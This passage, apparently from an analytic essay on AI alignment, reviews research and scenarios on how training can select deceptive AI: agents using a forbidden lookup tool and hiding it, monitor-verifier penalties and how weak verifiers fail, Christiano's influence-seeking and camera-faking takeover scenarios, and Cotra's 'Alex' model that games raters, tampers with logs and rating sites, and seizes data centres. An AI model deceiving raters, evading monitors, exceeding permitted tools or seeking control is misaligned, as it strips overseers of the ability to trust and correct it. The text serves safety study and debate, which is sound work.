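The reason is short. Write Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) for a policy's evaluation error. Since π_obs looks at least as good as π\*,

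$$J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) + \Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) + \Delta(\pi^*)$$

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) \;>\; 0$$

So a worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much in evaluation error as it loses in true return. In the first version of the example, the hiding policy loses 0.5 in true return and gains 1.5 in evaluation error. The theorem follows because Δ = E⁺ − E⁻, so Δ can rise only if the overestimation grows or the underestimation shrinks.

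The theorem allows an overestimated policy to be the best one, and Lang and colleagues construct cases where it is. An overseer who finds that raters overrate a model has found an evaluation error, but still has to check whether that error led training to choose a worse policy.

Raters cannot always avoid this problem by changing how they give feedback. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses among three outcomes, and raters cannot distinguish the best one, A, from one of the two worse ones, B. The third, C, looks different, and an agent that aims for A sometimes reaches C by accident. If raters favour the appearance that A and B share, training selects B, because aiming for B produces that appearance every time. If they favour the appearance of C, training selects C, so no pattern of feedback makes aiming for A the highest-scoring choice.

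Developers might instead correct for the evaluator's limited view when they train the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small settings, giving the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the installation example with even odds. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn from the comparisons how much the evaluator would value each outcome. In real use, developers would also have to estimate the evaluator's beliefs.

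The theory is a limited guide to actual training. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that fully maximises the learned reward, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. It also assumes an evaluator who assigns probabilities to entire episodes and calculates averages. Lang and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but consider it generous, since real evaluators could do at least as badly. Their experiments used simulated evaluators and a handful of possible states, though other researchers have since found language models that learned to mislead human raters.

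### When penalties can close the gap

If a policy gains from evaluation error, overseers can try to remove that gain. In the previous section's grab example, the rule was that the expected penalty must exceed the benefit. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of that rule for J_obs.

Their method adds two models to the training. A *monitor* reads the full record of what the agent did, including the parts the task's scoring ignores, and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none. A *verifier*, which stays fixed during training, checks the monitor's claim against the record. A correct accusation earns the monitor c points, a correct report of no deception earns 0, and anything else loses it c points. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty of λ times the score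 of any accusation the verifier upholds.

Assume first that the verifier is perfect and that at least one of the truly best policies is honest. Call it π\*. Let V(s) be c if the agent deceives in episode s, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the agent's best response if every deceptive policy π satisfies

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[V(s)\big] \;>\; \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*)$$

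The left side is the expected verified penalty and the right side is what the policy gains from evaluation error. To see why this is enough, compare the agent's total payoff from π with its payoff from π\*. The difference is

$$\big[J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[V(s)\big]$$

The first bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher true return than π\*. The condition makes the rest negative, so deception is never advantageous.

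In the installation example with even odds, hiding errors gains 1.5 points from evaluation error, and half of the episodes contain a hidden failure. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, a penalty above 3 points for each one satisfies the condition. A penalty above 2 would be enough, because the hiding policy's observed return is only 1 point higher. The condition is stricter than necessary because it leaves out the policy's loss in true return.

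Real verifiers make mistakes, so let ε be the largest possible error in the verifier's expected score. A correct report from the monitor should outscore an incorrect one by at least c, and errors in the two scores can reduce that lead by at most 2ε. As long as ε is below c/2, the monitor still does best by reporting correctly. The result for the agent then holds under a stricter penalty condition. But a very large λ can now do harm, because an honest agent may also be penalized when it is falsely accused.

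Li and colleagues tested the method on three small open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The agents did three kinds of task:

- In a role-playing task, the agent's private work log described a past mistake or misdeed, and a user asked about the consequences.
- In SearchQA, the agent answered factual questions with a search tool. It could also reach a lookup tool that contained the answers, which its instructions said it was not authorised to use.
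- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it had to buy a suitable product without using two restricted tools.

A reward model scored the role-playing, and fixed rules scored the answers and purchases. No person rated anything during training.

The clearest sign of selection came from SearchQA before the researchers added a monitor, when the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of episodes with a forbidden lookup from under 1% to over 99% in all three models. Each answer had to state its sources, and the agents failed to disclose the lookup in only 5–15% of episodes. One would expect this when the lookup isn't penalized, since hiding it earns no extra reward.

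Li and colleagues write that this training drove deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but in their own role-playing results, Qwen3-8B's deception rate fell from 69% to 31%.

When the monitor trained alongside the agent, the results were much better:

| Outcome | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the trained monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-playing | 31–93% | 6–9% |
| Forbidden lookups in SearchQA | over 99% | 0% |
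| Correct SearchQA answers without the lookup | 0% | 38–47% |
| WebShop success without restricted tools | 0–2% | 67–86% |

The ranges cover the three models. Another AI model judged deception in the role-playing and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 480. A smaller monitor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, oversaw Qwen3-8B about as well as a monitor of the agent's own size. Training the monitor mattered. With an otherwise identical monitor that stayed fixed, role-playing deception remained between 22% and 97%.

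The researchers also weakened the verifier. In two of the weakened versions, its measured error rose above the limit of c/2, and the agent used the forbidden lookup almost every time. The agent almost never used the lookup with the full verifier or with a third weakened version whose error stayed below the limit. This fits the theory, although the measurement is an average over many episodes and the theorem limits the worst case.

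These results depend on the record containing the evidence. The monitor could read the forbidden lookup in the agent's history, and the role-playing log contained an explicit statement of the misdeed. The method therefore suits cases where evaluators skip evidence that is in the record. It helps less when an effect appears after the episode ends, or when neither the monitor nor the verifier understands an action's significance.

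### Which conditions the hand meets

The hand clearly meets the third condition, since the raters could not tell hovering from grasping when they assigned the score. It also fits the pattern of direct selection, although the behaviour selected was a false grasp rather than influence. Hovering occurred during training, raised the score and became the policy's settled behaviour. OpenAI published no before-and-after figures for hovering, but such figures exist for the forbidden lookup in the SearchQA experiment.

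The first condition fails because the hand's position earned only approval and gave the policy no new ability to affect anything. The SearchQA agents had the lookup tool from the start and kept nothing after an episode ended. The hand's raters also had no attempts to gain influence to mark down, so the case cannot show whether punishing open attempts favours hidden ones.

There is also no sign that the hand's policy could predict what raters would notice or that it had aims beyond the task, and it needed neither to hover in front of one fixed camera.

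## Christiano's scenarios of influence-seeking policies and captured sensors

The robot hand fooled its raters but gained no power by doing so. Paul Christiano, first author on the paper about the hand's training method, has described two ways a more capable system might combine false appearances with influence. In one, a policy does good work because good work leads to influence. In the other, an AI quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake the camera footage people use to judge it. Nobody has observed either scenario in full, but both are detailed enough to examine how plausible each step is.

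### Good work as a route to influence

The influence-seeker scenario makes up the second half of *What failure looks like*. Christiano begins with things that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. They can come to dominate a complex system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. Christiano uses "influence" to mean power generally, with control of the military as a central example. He clarified this after a Vox article took the word to mean skill at persuading people.

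Machine learning tries out many policies and refines the ones that score well. Suppose one of them seeks influence and understands that developers deploy high-scoring systems and give them more to do. Its best strategy during training is to do the work well, so its scores will look like those of a policy that simply does what its developers want. The evaluator might understand every line of the work and still not know why the policy is doing it.

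One reason for reassurance, according to Christiano, is that training modifies successful policies a little at a time rather than picking finished ones at random. A policy might therefore be doing roughly the right thing early on, when any influence-seeking would be too crude to score well.

That head start may not last. Eventually training reaches policies that are sophisticated enough to pursue influence well but still understand the intended goal imperfectly. Suppose an office assistant averages 80 points out of 100 because it misjudges how much detail people want in a report. One small change to its weights gives it a better idea of what a good report is for, and another makes it slightly keener to please whoever decides how widely the company will use it. If each change brings the average to 81, training favors neither, because it selects only on the score. This is why Christiano thinks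 a slight increase in influence-seeking could be as good a modification as a slightly better conception of the goal.

Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such policies. He worried mainly because many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

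Under the rule for odds from the RLHF objective, an influence-seeker that starts at odds of one to a thousand stays there if it scores the same as the intended policy. But evaluators make mistakes, and a policy that caters to those mistakes will outscore one that does what the evaluators would want if they knew everything. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148, raising them to roughly one to seven. These numbers are only a rough illustration, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same general point that if disobeying the developers sometimes earns more reward, training works against the motives they intended.

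The argument from the variety of possible goals is weaker than it looks. A reader of that essay objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, since training doesn't draw from all possible goals with equal probability. Anthropic, for instance, has proposed a "persona selection model" in which a language model resembles an actor who can play a vast range of characters, including the AI assistant. If that is a good description, the argument depends on how many of the characters a model is likely to play seek influence, and that proportion could be very different from the proportion of possible goals that favor seeking influence.

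### Why seeming nice becomes the best strategy

Christiano argues that if overseers try to protect themselves by giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Suppose a company extends its office assistant's access whenever an inspection finds that it has handed back permissions it didn't need. An assistant that seeks influence then has a reason to hand them back before each inspection. A careless test can make matters worse, because an influence-seeker would aggressively game whatever standard the overseers applied.

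Tests can still work if the policy doesn't know what they cover. A surprise inspection of the permission records may catch an assistant that tidies up only before scheduled ones. Christiano says more generally that attempts to suppress influence-seeking, which he calls "immune systems", rest on the suppressor having some *epistemic advantage*, meaning it knows or understands something the influence-seeker does not. Once influence-seekers can outthink an immune system, they can avoid it or even compromise it. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the checking, and training could then produce influence-seeking in the checkers too.

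*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect better from automated checkers. A monitor that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by covering for the system it watches, even a copy of itself, because hiding a violation only puts that reward at risk. This works as long as developers can recognise a violation when the monitor reports it. If an attack is too subtle for careful inspection to identify, the monitor has no reason to expect a reward for reporting it. The watched system might also persuade the monitor that it will reward silence after taking control.

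In Christiano's scenario, influence-seekers spend the early years making themselves useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company runs off with money. Developers who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or natural disaster then gives influence-seekers more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from cooperating.

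One commenter doubted this last step because the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, giving them an incentive to police each other. The commenter noted that world leaders could all launch coups at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Another commenter replied that something similar did happen in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), described two self-sustaining situations. Each system may behave because it expects the others to stop it, or each may rebel because it expects the others to join in. A shock such as a war could tip the first situation into the second. He put the plausibility of the talk's conclusions at "tens of percent" rather than very likely.

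The 2019 scenario is also vague about the collapse. A commenter who reread the essay for examples lowered their confidence in it after finding that it didn't specify whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would need to cooperate. That criticism applies to the collapse much more than to the claim about training.

### From reward to influence after release

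Redwood's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* restates the claim about training more precisely. It follows the fate of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions, rather than of whole policies. An example is a circuit that makes a robot grab rubbish when it sees some. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the model's actions depend on it. The essay suggests, as an illustration, removing a pattern c and measuring how much the model's behaviour in a situation x changes:

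$$I(c;x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{-c}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the full model, π₋c is the model without the pattern, and D_KL is the measure of difference that RLHF uses for its drift penalty. Suppose the office assistant would ask for the whole shared drive 1% of the time without the pattern. The pattern's influence is about 0.64 if the assistant asks 50% of the time with the pattern, but only about 0.003 if it asks 2% of the time.

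This is influence over the model's behaviour, which doesn't imply influence over the world. For example, a pattern could determine every word of a chatbot that nobody uses.

The essay then draws a causal graph for a simplified coding agent, whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The main path runs as follows:

*motive → actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence on behaviour after release → long-term power*

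A *motive* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. The actions affect the tests and the reward model's score, which together determine the reward. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the actions in proportion to the reward, and so strengthens the patterns inside the model that favoured them. Those patterns have more effect on what the model does after release, when it may gain power if people give it important work. Describing a model as having motives is a way to predict its behaviour, and the essay does not assume that the network has a separate part for each motive.

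Several kinds of motive could produce top-scoring behaviour in training. They differ in where their aim lies on the path:

| Kind of motive | What it aims at | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge (a patchwork of motives) | Various things that led to reward in training, such as passing tests | Depends on the patchwork, and may look much like training |
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or being selected for use | Probably keeps doing what would earn reward or keep it in use |
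| Schemer | Something that being in use would help it achieve | Tries to gain long-term power |

Christiano's influence-seeker is closest to the schemer. Schemers have an advantage because almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming. But a schemer also has to reason that it should pursue reward only as long as this serves its real goal, and that reasoning never changes its behaviour in training. The essay suggests that the reasoning might fade from disuse, leaving a system that simply seeks reward. If so, training could remove some of the influence-seekers that Christiano worries about.

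Readers questioned the step from reward to influence. One asked whether it holds only for the few models that developers release, and suspected that the word "influence" came from someone who already expected AI to seek power. The reply was that the phrase refers to a pattern's effect on behaviour in deployment, not to long-term power-seeking. This clears up the word, but the question about release is a good one, because reward strengthens a pattern only within the model in training, and developers decide separately whether to release that model. The essay treats developers' testing as a correction to the basic graph.

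Another reader asked what happens if models keep learning after release. The reply was that one has to choose a particular moment and trace everything that gave a pattern influence by then. The follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and that AI motives may likewise change during deployment as copies of a model communicate and build up memories. A motive could then become common without having earned more reward.

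### What remains after developers remove the visible cases

*Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes *reward-seekers*, which want a high reward on the current task, from *deployment influence-seekers*, which want to be the system that does the work after release and will give up reward to achieve this.

Developers should be able to notice a reward-seeker at first, since it would fail tests that openly offer high reward for harmful behaviour. It might also brazenly try to take over the scoring system, because it may not care what happens once it has its reward. Deciding what to do next is harder. If developers train the model to pass these tests, a reward-seeker may learn to distrust the offer, or training may favour a deployment influence-seeker, which would have refused the offer anyway. Developers could also release a model they know has bad motives, or hold it back and fall behind their competitors.

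This adds a mechanism to Christiano's point about seeming nice. It can apply even if developers don't train on the tests themselves, because training on something closely related may teach the model to recognise evaluations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reports that this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well. They write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on data reserved for testing, and play down problems in their work. The essay describes this misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Separate bad habits would produce the same behaviour, however, so this behaviour is weak evidence that any current model seeks influence.

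Redwood Research considers most fitness-seekers safer than schemers. Developers can often satisfy them with few resources, and separate copies don't share a goal because each cares about its own reward. The deployment influence-seeker is the exception in nearly every respect, because it has a reason to hide and might want the most important work for itself.

The essay's most immediate concern is that fitness-seekers will do good work only where somebody can check it, rather than that they will take over. It compares the result to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it. Safety research would suffer more than research on making AI more capable, because capabilities are easier to measure. Later, an outsider might win over a fitness-seeker by promising it reward, or its goals might change during a long deployment. A sufficiently capable one might also conclude that taking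 control is the most reliable way to secure its reward. The essay calls this analysis "inherently speculative".

One proposed remedy is to give such a system the reward it seeks as long as it appears to cooperate. Another is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training to exploit flaws in the scoring. Exploiting them then counts as following instructions, so the reward no longer favours disobedience.

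### A planner judged by its cameras

Christiano's camera scenario doesn't require a schemer or a fitness-seeker. It appears in *My research methodology* (2021), where he explains that he looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disastrous failure. He rejects a method if there is even one such story, even if it is unlikely.

The method is a form of human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and controls some machinery. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People rate these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. When the AI is in use, it searches for the plan whose video the second model predicts will be rated highest.

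The failure takes four steps:

1. The predictive model comes to understand the world better than the people who rate its videos.
2. Some plans gain influence in ways that are obvious to the model but invisible to people. For example, the AI might change a few configuration files, which creates a security hole that no human would spot, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.
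3. The AI can use this influence to control what the cameras record.
4. Faked footage can look much better than anything the AI could really achieve, so the search selects a plan that covertly gathers resources and produces the fake.

The robot hand exploited a camera angle that it could not change, and OpenAI fixed the problem by making the scene easier to read. The planner changes the evidence itself, so a clearer scene would not help if the planner also controls the picture of that scene. In Lang and colleagues' terms, it raises its observed return by tampering with the observation function. Influence now helps the planner directly, because better access to computers and cameras lets it produce a better fake.

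The planner compares plans only by the predicted rating of the resulting video. It gathers resources only because the highest-rated video requires them. It doesn't have to value power, resent its overseers or care about what happens after the footage ends.

Christiano considered this kind of failure "pretty likely eventually" but far from certain, and thought it might take a long time to appear.

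### How each fix moves the problem

In a short story from the same year, Christiano imagines people trying to repair such systems. Companies have put AI in charge of factories, investments and defence, and people judge it by results because they can no longer follow the details. At first, people discover the failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine.

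People respond sensibly by heavily penalizing a system for fraud discovered as late as the following year. This deters fraud that people will discover, but the AI's target becomes a record that still looks clean next year. People also audit the auditors, but other AI systems do that work, and their training also rewards findings that people accept. People install more sensors, so that faking what they show means fooling a hundred cameras rather than one. That is much harder, but machines increasingly design, build and connect the cameras.

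In this scenario, people also train AI watchdogs to warn them of hidden dangers. Those trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way that people understand, while other watchdogs report that all is well. Eventually people can't tell the real warnings from the false ones. The machines then seize the sensors and data centres and stop anyone who tries to intervene, without any of this appearing in a report.

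In a 2023 talk, Christiano arranges such failures on a scale from mild to drastic. An AI might flatter its evaluators, write code that breaks their tests, create false logs, or replace the program that lets people log in to a server, so that they can't find out what happened. At the drastic end, AI systems together remove people's ability to correct anything. Developers adopt more thorough evaluation partly to stop the milder tricks, but a more drastic trick could still defeat it.

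Christiano doesn't expect steady progression along this scale, because a half-measure is a mistake from the AI's point of view if people later discover it. Suppose an AI breaks a server and people give it a low mark. It could learn not to tamper with servers, or it could learn to prevent anyone from giving it the low mark. Both would avoid the penalty, and Christiano finds it "very unclear" which one training would produce. Cotra's account of how punishment can teach patience depends on the same uncertainty.

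Trained AI assistants could help people evaluate plans by pointing out consequences they had missed. *My research methodology* argues that this may not be enough, because the planner may know about things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. That knowledge comes from an enormous search through possible models of the world, and Christiano sees no way to divide the search into pieces that assistants could do or check. People could refuse to rely on the planner's model, but they would lose out to competitors who do rely on it. If they trust it, they still face the original problem of plans with consequences they cannot see.

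Another proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano's first story about how this would fail turned out to be impossible, because it required a computer to simulate itself in full physical detail. He thought a more realistic version of the story was still possible. Overall, he gave a 25–50% chance of finding a training method for which he could not tell a plausible story of disastrous failure.

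Christiano has also given an important argument against his own scenario. In a discussion below *What failure looks like*, he wrote that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors involve intermediate stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognise those hints, and the plan would then receive a low reward. For instance, before an AI can fake a hundred cameras, it has to find a weakness, gain access and move data that its task doesn't require it to move. An older model that reads the logs may not grasp the whole plan, but it can flag an unexplained login. Christiano thinks this defence will eventually break down, but "quite late".

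The argument is strongest for a policy that learns by trial and error, since it would have to make many clumsy attempts before it got good at tampering. A planner can work out the whole scheme before acting, but its plan still contains the suspicious login, and a checker that examines the steps as well as the final video has a chance to reject it.

Christiano's median expectation in that discussion was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to typically avoid the most overt failures, such as compromised sensors, for a long time. The short story assumes that alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. When asked why no inspection system would earn a reward by exposing the plot, he answered that the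 plan would have to look harmless to people even after someone had pointed out every catch. He acknowledged that this made the story more pessimistic than his default view.

### Which conditions each scenario assumes

Both scenarios assume most of the eight conditions rather than providing evidence for them, but they don't assume the same ones:

| Condition | Influence-seeker | Camera planner |
|---|---|---|
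| 1. The system gains influence | Yes, mostly after release | Yes, as part of the plan |
| 2. Evaluators punish attempts they notice | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Evaluators have a blind spot | The motive behind good work | The covert steps and the faked footage |
| 4. It gains influence unnoticed in training | Not required | Not required, since the search happens in use |
| 5. Gaining influence raises the score | Not required, since good work does | Yes |
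| 6. Training makes the behaviour more common | Assumed, at an unknown rate | Only if training also rewards such plans |
| 7. It acts differently when evaluators would notice | Yes | Yes |
| 8. It has aims that outlast the task | Yes | No |

The influence-seeker scenario mainly supports the idea that training selects for patience, since the policy behaves well until it can safely misbehave. If the policy's motive doesn't earn it a higher score than the intended policy, the scenario is also a case of neutral survival.

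The camera scenario is closer to direct selection, because influence produces the higher rating. In the original version, though, the selection happens in the planner's search, and training only supplies the models the planner uses. The short story's systems fit the definition better because they learn from the results of their decisions. In their case, the argument depends on whether an AI can get past the stages at which a weaker checker would catch it.

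## Cotra's training game, in which punishing failed power grabs teaches patience

Christiano's influence-seeker behaves well until it can safely stop, but he says little in his essay about how training would teach a policy to wait. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a much more detailed account in 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. It follows an invented model called Alex from its first training task to the point where its copies overthrow the people who made it. Those people, who work for a company called Magma, make a real effort to train Alex to behave well.

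### Alex, Magma and three assumptions

Alex does the work of a scientist at a desk, taking in an image of a computer screen and producing a keystroke. Magma first trains it to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that range from maths puzzles to business advice. People score the results, sometimes with the help of automatic measures. Cotra calls this *human feedback on diverse tasks*. It applies RLHF to nearly everything people do on a computer, and developers already used all its basic techniques in 2022.

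Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- *Racing forward*: companies train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- *Human feedback scales far*: with larger models and harder tasks, this method eventually produces systems that can advance science and technology on their own.
- *Naive safety effort*: companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

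Cotra finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, without claiming they are true. She also simplifies the story by having Magma train Alex in a closed lab and then deploy it, though she expected real development to be gradual, with no clear line between training and deployment.

Magma needs Alex to apply a broad understanding of the world to new problems and make creative long-term plans, because research requires both abilities. Cotra argues that Alex would then develop situational awareness. A dog can learn that it is less likely to get yelled at if it takes food while nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. Alex would understand its position at least as well as a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Its training contains many clues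 about that position, and Magma has good reason to add more, since a model that automates AI research has to know how people train models like itself.

### Why honesty can at best tie

With that understanding, Alex can notice when an honest answer would score worse than a pleasing one. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by keeping quiet. Modern raters presumably have mistaken convictions too. Alex could also make Magma's supply chain noticeably more efficient from day to day while making it more vulnerable to rare shortages in ways people don't notice.

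In a companion piece, Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra adds that Alex might use blunter methods, such as editing the log of its actions before raters see it or altering the rating website so that clicking "thumbs down" records a "thumbs up". She considers these more speculative, partly because people would react much more strongly if they found out.

*Playing the training game* means knowingly doing whatever scores best, including against the overseers' intent. Its advantage over honest obedience is easy to write down. In a training situation s, let H(s) be the score for honest obedience and M(s) the score for the best alternative that Alex can find. A policy that always picks the higher of the two leads the honest policy by an average of

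$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max\big(0,\; M(s)-H(s)\big)\big]$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if training never puts Alex in a situation where it could gain by being dishonest. So honesty can at best tie, in which case the scores don't determine which strategy Alex learns.

Suppose two tasks in a hundred offer a gain of 5 points for misleading the rater. Over the hundred tasks, playing the training game earns 10 points more than honesty. But the formula holds only if Alex always knows which option will score higher. If Alex also falls for one trap and loses 20 points, honesty earns 10 points more. The argument therefore requires a model that is very good at telling real opportunities from traps, and a less capable model might score better by staying honest.

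### What each safety measure leaves in place

When Magma's researchers notice bad behaviour, they create training situations that tempt Alex to repeat it, penalise Alex if it does, and then test Alex on new examples. Cotra expects this to eliminate the bad behaviour that people can understand and test for. Eventually, the researchers can't catch Alex doing anything wrong with any test they can devise.

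She goes through the standard measures and argues that each one changes which acts score best, but still leaves some dishonest acts that score better than honesty:

| Measure | What it discourages | What may still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Better-informed raters | Lies that experts would catch | Misleading the best experts Magma can hire |
| Asking Alex to act as a wise and ethical person would | Some careless or unkind answers | Acting as ordinary people imagine such a person would |
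| Requiring evidence for its claims | False claims in fields where proof is easy to check | Persuasive but flawed arguments about policy or economics |
| More varied raters and tasks | Tricks that work on only one kind of rater | Flattery, which works on most people |
| Staged temptations | Taking opportunities that might be traps | Taking opportunities that people could not have staged |
| Penalties after the fact | Acts that people may discover and punish later | Acts that nobody will be able to punish |

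Cotra grants that staged temptations may help more than this suggests, because an Alex that can't tell a trap from a real opportunity will pass up some real ones too. But they fail when Alex knows something that people don't. For example, if it finds a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that no engineer at Magma has, it can infer that nobody planted the flaw.

More varied training could even backfire. In a narrow set of tasks, a simple rule such as "be helpful and honest" might always earn the best score, but a long series of strange situations gives Alex more practice at working out from scratch what the raters want.

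### How penalties teach patience

Suppose Magma catches Alex bypassing the company's security. The obvious response is to give Alex a large negative reward, search the records for similar acts and penalise those too. Cotra expects this to sharply reduce the bad behaviour that Magma can detect, but also to shift Alex's best strategy toward avoiding only acts that "humans could plausibly punish later". An act can escape later punishment because nobody discovers it, or because the people who discover it can no longer do anything about it.

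The grab formula from the worked example can cover both. Let d be the chance that people ever discover the act, and k the chance that they can still punish it when they do. The average extra reward is then

$$r = g - d\,k\,P$$

Hiding an act lowers d. Taking control of the computers that hold the rewards lowers k, which can make even a completely open act worthwhile. With a gain g of 3 points and a penalty P of 10, an open grab (d = 1) is worthwhile once k falls below 30%. If Magma raises the penalty to 100, k must fall below 3%. In this simple model, a harsher penalty makes the policy wait for a safer opportunity, and its record stays clean while it waits.

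In the discussion below the post, Cotra argued that penalties after the fact would also undermine short time horizons, a safeguard Carlsmith found promising. If Magma may revise a score weeks later, training favours models that respond to the final score. This has some benefits, since Alex no longer gains by exploiting a careless rater if an auditor will check the work later. But a model that cares about the final score may also accept low scores for a while so that it can take over the data centre and rewrite them. The commenter she was answering was convinced that such training would lengthen a model's horizon, but thought its long-term aim might still be to make people happy.

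Punishment can teach patience only if Alex first attempts some power grabs that fail. Another commenter thought such failures very unlikely, because Alex would lose little by waiting a few months and could lose everything in a failed attempt. If so, Magma would never see a warning sign, and Alex's patience would come from its own planning. The danger would be just as great, but punishment would not have caused it.

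### From small deceptions to a takeover

Cotra acknowledges that Alex has so far done roughly what employees, advertisers and politicians do all the time, and she doesn't think a little manipulation in the lab would be an existential threat. She worries instead that training has taught Alex some strategy other than straightforward obedience, and that this strategy could lead to very different behaviour once Alex has more power.

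Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to the internet and puts them to work on research. The copies design better chips and software and earn money, which lets Magma run more copies. Soon its staff can follow events no better than someone from 1700 could follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They still give out rewards, but they have to base them on crude signs such as profits and whether people seem better off.

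Cotra argues that at some point Alex can expect more reward from seizing control than from continuing to please people, because it could then give itself the maximum reward permanently. Control would also be useful if Alex wanted something else, such as the continued use that some of Redwood Research's fitness-seekers want. One reader asked why Alex would need to overpower humanity rather than just seize a data centre. Cotra answered a similar question by saying that people could destroy the data centres, so AIs that wanted to escape human control would in effect be at war with anyone able to regain control.

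The largest step in Cotra's argument is her inference that Alex, which was rewarded in training for small deceptions, would carry out a takeover, which it has never practised. She describes this as Alex generalising well, since it applies the skill it learned, getting a high reward, to new circumstances. She therefore expects the problem to get worse as models improve.

The lab and deployment phases meet different conditions from the list of eight. In the lab, Alex's undetected deceptions raise its score, but most of them bring it no influence. Tampering with the rating system would be an exception, because it would give Alex influence over its own training. After deployment Alex gains a great deal of influence, but training cannot have made a successful takeover more common, since it happens only once. Magma continues to train the deployed copies, so it could still reward smaller gains of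 control before a takeover, though Cotra's argument for the takeover doesn't depend on that.

### Whether training would ever reward disempowering people

A broadly sympathetic commenter on the original post challenged this step. The commenter agreed that raters' mistakes would teach Alex things like hiding its failures, but argued that some acts would never raise its score in the lab, such as harming people, making overseers predictably less happy, or disempowering them in a way they could recover from. Avoiding such acts is simple and consistently rewarded, so the commenter expected it to become a major part of what Alex wants. A takeover would then conflict with many of Alex's motives.

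Cotra basically agreed that nothing in the lab would directly reward Alex for an act like killing people, and that the bad acts that earned reward would be subtle. But she argued that playing the training game would still beat honest friendliness in many cases, so a purely honest policy probably wouldn't survive training. If Alex also had a motive to help people, its motive to get reward would override it whenever the two conflicted, because pursuing reward would lead to higher scores. Alex would have to work out the takeover in an unfamiliar situation, but Magma trains it to do that kind of reasoning.

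The commenter accepted that a little deception would often earn more reward, but asked whether Alex would learn to reason about reward in general or just learn each of the raters' mistakes separately. This seems crucial, because an Alex that had learned many separate exceptions to honesty might flatter its raters and exaggerate its results without any inclination to seize a data centre. Cotra gives good reason to think that training would select against perfect honesty, but less reason to think that it would select for a general pursuit of reward.

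The objection is therefore strong against the idea that training directly selects for takeover. It is weaker against the idea that training selects for small gains of control that improve the work, like the office assistant's spare permissions, because those can raise the score in the lab.

### Whether honesty is simpler or comes first

Some researchers expect training to favour honesty even if it scores slightly worse, because an honest model doesn't have to keep its beliefs separate from what it tells people. Cotra concedes in the Cold Takes appendices that this might be decisive if honesty scored almost as well, but she expects a significant gap. She points out that people also find lying difficult, but undercover agents still do it when their lives depend on it.

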